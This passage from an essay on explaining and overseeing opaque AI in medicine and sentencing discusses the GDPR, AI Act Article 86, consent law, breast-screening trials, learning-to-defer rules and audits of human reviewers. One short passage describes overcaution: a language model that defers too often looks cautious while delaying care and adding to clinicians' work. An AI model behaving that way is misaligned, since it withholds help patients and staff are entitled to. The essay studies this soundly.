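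In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The court ruled that she could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

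A company can often supply that kind of explanation without understanding its own model, by changing one input and running the software again. Suppose the triage software in Ibrahim and Hudson's example rated the woman with sepsis low risk at a heart rate of 85 but would have rated her high risk at 110. A doctor who knew that beta-blockers slow the heart would see the problem at once. The method is less useful for scans, because a patient learns nothing from being told that different pixels would have changed the result. It can also mislead when changing either of two inputs alone has no effect but changing both does.

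The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. Austria could not automatically rule out access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. In *Loomis*, by contrast, neither the judges nor the defendant saw the formula.

If a person really weighs the score with other evidence, these GDPR rights may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap because it covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even when a human makes them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people significantly affected by such a decision can demand an explanation if they believe it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure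 and "the main elements of the decision taken".

This can be much less than an explanation of the output. A hospital might tell the woman that the software rated her as low risk, and that staff saw her later because of this rating and her borderline vital signs. She would then know the software's role and the main elements of the staff's decision, but not why the software discounted her confusion. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the hospital's answer would not be enough if the rating had largely determined when staff saw her. The article's wording allows either view.

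Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the act's annex, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc concludes that the article can be useful even if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. It adds most for decisions with real human involvement. The annex includes emergency triage, so a patient like the woman with sepsis could invoke the article in an EU country. A woman whose radiologist had used Transpara generally could not, because medical devices fall under the act through a different list.

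It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. But the rules that classify a listed use as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. The exemption for older systems also appears to cover the whole act, including this right.

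### Consent to treatment

Patients also have an older right to information, which does not depend on the software. Before treating a patient, a doctor must normally explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and get the patient's agreement. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) concerned a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician had not mentioned a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The baby suffered severe injuries. The UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to find it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

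This test covers information that matters to the patient's choice, which often doesn't include how a computer reached its result. If the endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst but the software flags a suspicious lump, her patient would probably want to know that the two assessments differ, how likely cancer is, and what could go wrong with a biopsy or with waiting. The doctor can explain all of this if she knows the software's error rates for similar patients. If nobody has measured them, she should say so, because that uncertainty also matters to the patient's choice.

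Opacity matters more when the output is the main reason for a drastic treatment, such as the double mastectomy in Holm's example. A reasonable patient would want to know that no one can give a reason beyond the system's accuracy. She could then ask for genetic tests, consult another doctor or refuse. Her consent can be valid without an explanation of the output, but it can hardly be valid if her doctor lets her think there is one.

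### A judge's reasons and a doctor's care

A judge's reasons are evidence that she thought carefully, but a court also owes them to the person it judges. *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992) concerned an air force officer whom a military court had convicted of disclosing secrets. He had five days to appeal but did not receive the full judgment until after that. The European Court of Human Rights found his trial unfair, because courts must state their grounds clearly enough for a defendant to make proper use of a right of appeal.

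A doctor's main duty is to take reasonable care. Under *Bolam* (1957), English courts ask whether she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors would accept. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the practice must also stand up to logical analysis. Her notes help show that she met this standard, but she can meet it while relying on something she cannot explain, as doctors did for decades with aspirin.

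The doctor in the clinic example could order another test and write in her notes how the flag and the normal examination each changed her estimate of the patient's risk. The flag remains unexplained, but its known error rates are a good medical reason to give it weight. Relying on software that nobody has tested on similar patients would be much harder to defend. If she follows a tested system and it turns out to be wrong, the law may still hold her liable for the manufacturer's fault, but that problem is about how liability is divided, not about whether she had reasons for her decision.

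A judge's reasons can look complete and still leave out the effect of a score. Suppose a defendant's record and the gravity of the crime would justify anything from three to six years in prison. Without a score, the judge would choose four years. After seeing a high score, she chooses five and writes a judgment that cites only the record and the crime. Every statement in it is true, and an appeal court would find that the reasons support the sentence. But they would support four years equally well, so the judgment contains no reason for the extra year.

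If the judge does mention the score, the defendant at least knows what to challenge but, like Loomis, cannot dispute how a secret formula weighed his record. Evidence that the score is accurate on average would help the judge justify using it, as the error rates helped the doctor, but it would not help the defendant show that he is an exception. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required other, independent reasons for the sentence. That does not solve the problem, because the judge in the example also had independent reasons, namely the record and the crime.

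This difference also arises within medicine. A patient who distrusts an unexplained flag can usually refuse the biopsy or see another doctor, whereas a defendant cannot refuse a sentence and can only appeal. But some patients are in the defendant's position. The woman with sepsis never agreed to wait behind other patients, and someone whom a hospital ranks low for a scarce treatment cannot choose to be ranked higher. They have a stronger claim to reasons they can dispute than a patient deciding whether to accept a doctor's advice. Article 86 partly reflects this, since it covers emergency triage but not most diagnostic software.

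## Ways of arranging review when no explanation is available

A hospital that can't get reasons from its software can still decide when reviewers see an output, which cases they spend time on, and how to check the reviewers' work. Most of the evidence on these arrangements comes from breast screening. European programmes usually have two people read every mammogram, so researchers can replace or add a reader and then wait to see which women develop cancer.

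### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer can record her own decision before the software's answer appears. A wrong answer then cannot influence her first reading, and the hospital gets two opinions to compare. Both opinions may still contain the same errors if they are based on the same image. The main drawback is that the software saves her no time, because she has to do all the work herself first.

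de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested a strict version of this in Aberdeen, in a study called GEMINI. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women as usual and reached a final decision without AI. They saw the software's opinion only if it would have recalled a woman for more tests and they had not. This happened 1,345 times. After a second look, which usually took less than 30 seconds, reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra check added about 10%. It also added 6% to the reading work and 11% to the number of recalls.

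Reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, and nobody yet knows how many of those women had a cancer that will appear later. The arrangement can catch a cancer that both readers missed, but it cannot prevent a needless recall, because the software's result never appears when the readers have already decided to recall a woman.

### AI as a second reader

Hospitals save more work if the software replaces one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists. When the radiologist and the software disagree, other people have to settle the case, much as in Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement.

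*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested that step on past mammograms from two London centres. The researchers combined the first reader's original decision with the output of a Google system, and 22 readers working in pairs settled the cases that needed arbitration. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women. The arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. Its sensitivity was 49.2%, compared with 48.0% for the human readers, and its specificity was 96.8%, compared with 96.5%. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that no reader had noticed at the time.

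The number of ordinary readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. The researchers still estimate a saving in total reading time. However, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates that if more women were called back for tests, raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the increase would take more radiologist time than replacing one reader saves.

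Using AI as an extra reader, as in Aberdeen, is safer for the patient but expensive. A British cost model, *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, found that adding AI to two human readers gave the largest health gain but was not cost-effective, while replacing one or both readers with AI was. A mixed arrangement might avoid the choice between safety and cost. In simulations, de Vries and colleagues let the software replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that nothing was wrong, and kept the extra check for cases that only the software flagged. This preserved the 10% increase in cancers detected and cut human readings by up to 31%.

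### Sorting cases by risk

Software can also determine how much human review each case gets. The largest test is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southwest Sweden that enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, the software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but first looked at the images without the software's marks. They were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

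*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers, those found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

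| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. So the trial showed that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it did not show that interval cancers became rarer. The AI group also had fewer large and invasive interval cancers.

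The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 ÷ 420 for the AI group. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, so AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, and treating them would be unnecessary. Of the 76, 23 were "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and include some that never would. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to study the next screening round, which should help distinguish cancers found earlier from those that would never have caused harm.

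The scores did concentrate the radiologists' effort on the examinations most likely to show cancer. In the first 80,000 women, screening found one cancer per 14 examinations with a score of 10, but only one per 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that cancer is very rare in a group should ask for stronger evidence before recalling someone from it. This is a sound use of error rates, but it means that a woman with a tumour and a low score has only one reader, who expects to find nothing. Lång and colleagues saw no harmful bias in the results, though they warn that over-reliance could grow as radiologists come to trust the software.

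The trial cannot separate the benefits of the sorting, the visible scores and the marks, and it was run at one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection also rose with AI in Denmark, from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, and that in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised. England began a trial in November 2026 that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

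A high AI risk score can also lead to a different test instead of another reader. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, some women with normal mammograms but high scores also had an MRI scan. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that their rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of that among similar women without the scan. MRI is too costly to offer everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*), so the score is useful for choosing who gets it. A second radiologist looking at the same mammogram might have missed the same tumours as the first, whereas the MRI supplied evidence that neither the first radiologist nor the software had.

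### Handing uncertain cases to a person

In MASAI a person still read every mammogram. "Learning to defer" goes further, because the software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. An early medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google. As Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, explain, it works with any system that gives a confidence score and needs no access to the system's workings or even to the images. The rule has four steps:

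1. Collect past cases with three facts for each: the AI's score from 0 (certainly healthy) to 1 (certainly ill), the clinician's conclusion, and whether the patient was in fact ill.
2. For each level of the score, estimate how often the AI was right and how often the clinician was right. Smooth the estimates across neighbouring scores, because there may be few cases at any one level.
3. Decide how much a missed illness matters compared with a false alarm, and weight the errors accordingly.
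4. For a new patient, accept the AI's answer if the AI did better at that score. Otherwise, send the case to a clinician, who reads it without the AI's answer.

Here is an invented example in which both kinds of error count equally:

| AI score | Scans | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 594 | 576 | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 300 | 210 | 255 | Clinician |
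| Above 0.8 | 100 | 95 | 90 | AI |
| All | 1,000 | 899 | 921 | 944 right under the rule |

The rule does better than either the AI or the clinician alone, and the clinician reads only 300 scans. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, reported a similar pattern on British mammograms. Compared with double reading, their deferral rule, CoDoC, produced 25% fewer false positives, found as many cancers and cut the clinicians' work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no rule based on confidence scores could have improved results significantly.

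These results come from historical records, so they assume that clinicians who receive only the difficult scans would read them as accurately as they did when those scans were mixed with many easy ones. The more serious weakness is that the rule cannot catch a confident mistake. The triage software in Ibrahim and Hudson's example rated the woman with sepsis as low risk. If low scores were usually right, CoDoC would accept that rating, and no clinician would review it.

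*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, whereas earlier studies had mostly used simulated ones. The classic method, which assigns each case to either the AI or a radiologist, was right 92.0% of the time, no better than the AI alone. A version with a third option, a radiologist who also sees the AI's output, reached 97.5%. It did just as well when it assigned cases based only on which disease was in question. A hospital could write such a rule as a short list of diseases, which would make the sorting transparent even though the AI is not. But the researchers had to pool several radiologists into one imaginary reader, and a real one may have different strengths.

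Reviewers' performance also varies over the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A rule that assigns cases as if performance were steady will send some to a tired reader when the AI would do better. Mou and colleagues adjusted the rule to the reader's recent record, which improved accuracy in simulations. In a clinic, though, the correct answers often arrive too late to keep that record up to date.

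Language models can also ask for missing information. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tests whether models diagnose, ask a question or pass the case to a clinician. It does not count deferral as a correct answer, because no clinically validated standard exists for when a model should defer. A model that defers too often would look cautious while delaying care and adding to clinicians' work.

Reviewers may prefer to check selected decisions rather than all of them. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

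### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

Software can also help without recommending anything. In a hypothesis-driven interface, the user picks a possible answer and the software shows evidence for and against it. This is meant to keep a recommendation from influencing how much evidence the user demands.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared such interfaces in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some had no AI, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Others received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without an explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who received recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence (a lower criterion, in signal detection terms). This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation.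 People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as those without AI.

If the participants had a sensitivity of 1, the largest shift in criterion, from 1.16 to 0.82, would raise the share of false themes they accept from about 5% to 9%, and the share of real themes they recognise from about 25% to 37%. People without AI were very cautious and missed many real themes, so this shift isn't necessarily worse. But if the question were whether a suspect committed a crime, the same shift would nearly double the number of innocent people accused.

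The shift also occurred among people who knew the task better. Decisions took longer with the hypothesis-driven interface, at 48.5 seconds each compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. The participants were not professionals and nothing depended on their answers, so the experiment is a stronger reason to run a trial with doctors than to change hospital practice.

### Planting known errors

A hospital can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing deliberately wrong outputs into the AI outputs they review and counting how many they catch. The software must reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anything reaches a patient. The hospital also has to count how often reviewers override correct outputs, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise pass.

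Such tests take time and give rough estimates. A reviewer who catches 28 of 40 planted errors has a measured rate of 70%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. If the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, adding 40 more also triples the number she sees, which may make her more alert and raise the rate being measured. That would be good for patients, but the measured rate would apply only while the testing continued.

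Reviewers can pass easy tests even as their accuracy falls. In an image-labelling project, Mou and colleagues found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. A hospital should therefore plant mistakes that its software has actually made, and spread them over the whole shift. The experiments with planted errors do not show whether regular testing would make doctors miss fewer errors.

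### Checking overrides against outcomes

In an override audit, the hospital records each time a reviewer overrides the software, and why, and later compares the decision with what happened to the patient. The London study shows what this can reveal. The reader or the software had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one, but fewer than a tenth remained flagged after arbitration. In all, the arbitrating pairs overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer. Abolishing arbitration would have been a poor remedy, because it also prevented roughly 3,900 needless recalls.

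Judging the reviewers by outcomes alone would have made them look worse than they were. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these the software had marked the wrong place. A reviewer who looked there and saw nothing suspicious was right about that spot. An audit needs to record both where the software pointed and whether the patient was ill.

Reviewers' reasons can also reveal a habit worth changing. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier mammograms available, compared with 51% of all the cases that went to arbitration with AI. In Aberdeen, the most common reason for dismissing a flag was that nothing had changed since the last mammogram. Some cancers grow slowly, so reviewers may be relying too much on the lack of change. A hospital could test this by following up the women whose flags it dismissed for that reason.

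These audits are slow. The London researchers needed 39 months of follow-up, and a hospital may have changed its software by then. Audits must also sample outputs that reviewers accepted, or they will miss the errors nobody noticed. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, a senior radiologist could do the auditing.

### What each arrangement needs to know

| Arrangement | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Judging first | Nothing to set up; error rates to weigh a disagreement |
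| AI as second reader | Error rates, and how often person and software err together |
| Sorting by risk | Error rates at each score |
| Learning to defer | Confidence scores, past outcomes and clinicians' past decisions |
| Evidence for and against | An account of the evidence on each side |
| Planted errors | Known mistakes, preferably the software's own |
| Override audits | Outcomes and the reviewers' reasons |

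Only the hypothesis-driven interface requires reasons from the software. The others can work with a fully opaque system if someone has measured its error rates. But those rates mainly determine who looks at a case and how closely. When a reader and the software disagree, someone still has to decide which is right, and reasons could help with that decision. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations might have kept some of the 93 flags from being overruled, but the experiments on heat maps give little reason to be confident of that.

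### Which could work in court

Having the reviewer judge before seeing the system's output would be the easiest arrangement to transfer to sentencing. A judge could record a provisional sentence before opening the risk report. This would take a few minutes, and nobody would need to know whether the defendant later reoffends. In the experiment on legal judgements with faulty AI support, people who judged first were less affected by the AI's errors. Comparing the provisional sentence with the final one would also show how much the risk score changed it, which nobody could establish in *Loomis*, so the defendant could challenge any extra time.

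Sending disagreements to a second person is harder. A small court may have no other judge available, and the defendant may have to wait in jail. A court could limit the practice to cases where a judge wants to detain someone with a low score, since a mistake there harms the defendant most. If a court sorts cases by risk, only a low score should shorten the process. A low score might lead to quick release, while a high score should lead to a longer hearing, just as it led to a second reader in MASAI.

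Learning to defer is poorly suited to courts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its method assumes past cases with known correct answers, recorded expert decisions and stable conditions. Courts do not know the correct answer for people they jailed. The software would also have to decide alone any case it did not pass to a judge, and European law does not allow software to make a judge's final decision.

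A tool that presents evidence for and against a hypothesis is closer to what judges already hear from the two sides. It could list the facts that suggest a defendant will miss court and those that suggest the opposite, though a judge would still need to check for facts it left out.

A court could test judges during training by planting errors in closed cases, since it cannot plant a false score in a real defendant's file. The tests would work best for errors that can be confirmed, such as another man's arrests in the record or an invented precedent. A single risk prediction cannot be confirmed in this way, because a judge who releases someone with a 30% risk has not necessarily made a mistake if that person is later arrested.

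Override audits are limited too, because they can't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and a single court may have too few cases for the comparison of lenient and strict judges that Angelova and colleagues used. An audit that counted only failed releases would push judges towards detention. To counter this, a court could also publish how many people with low risk scores each judge detained, and require a written reason for each detention.
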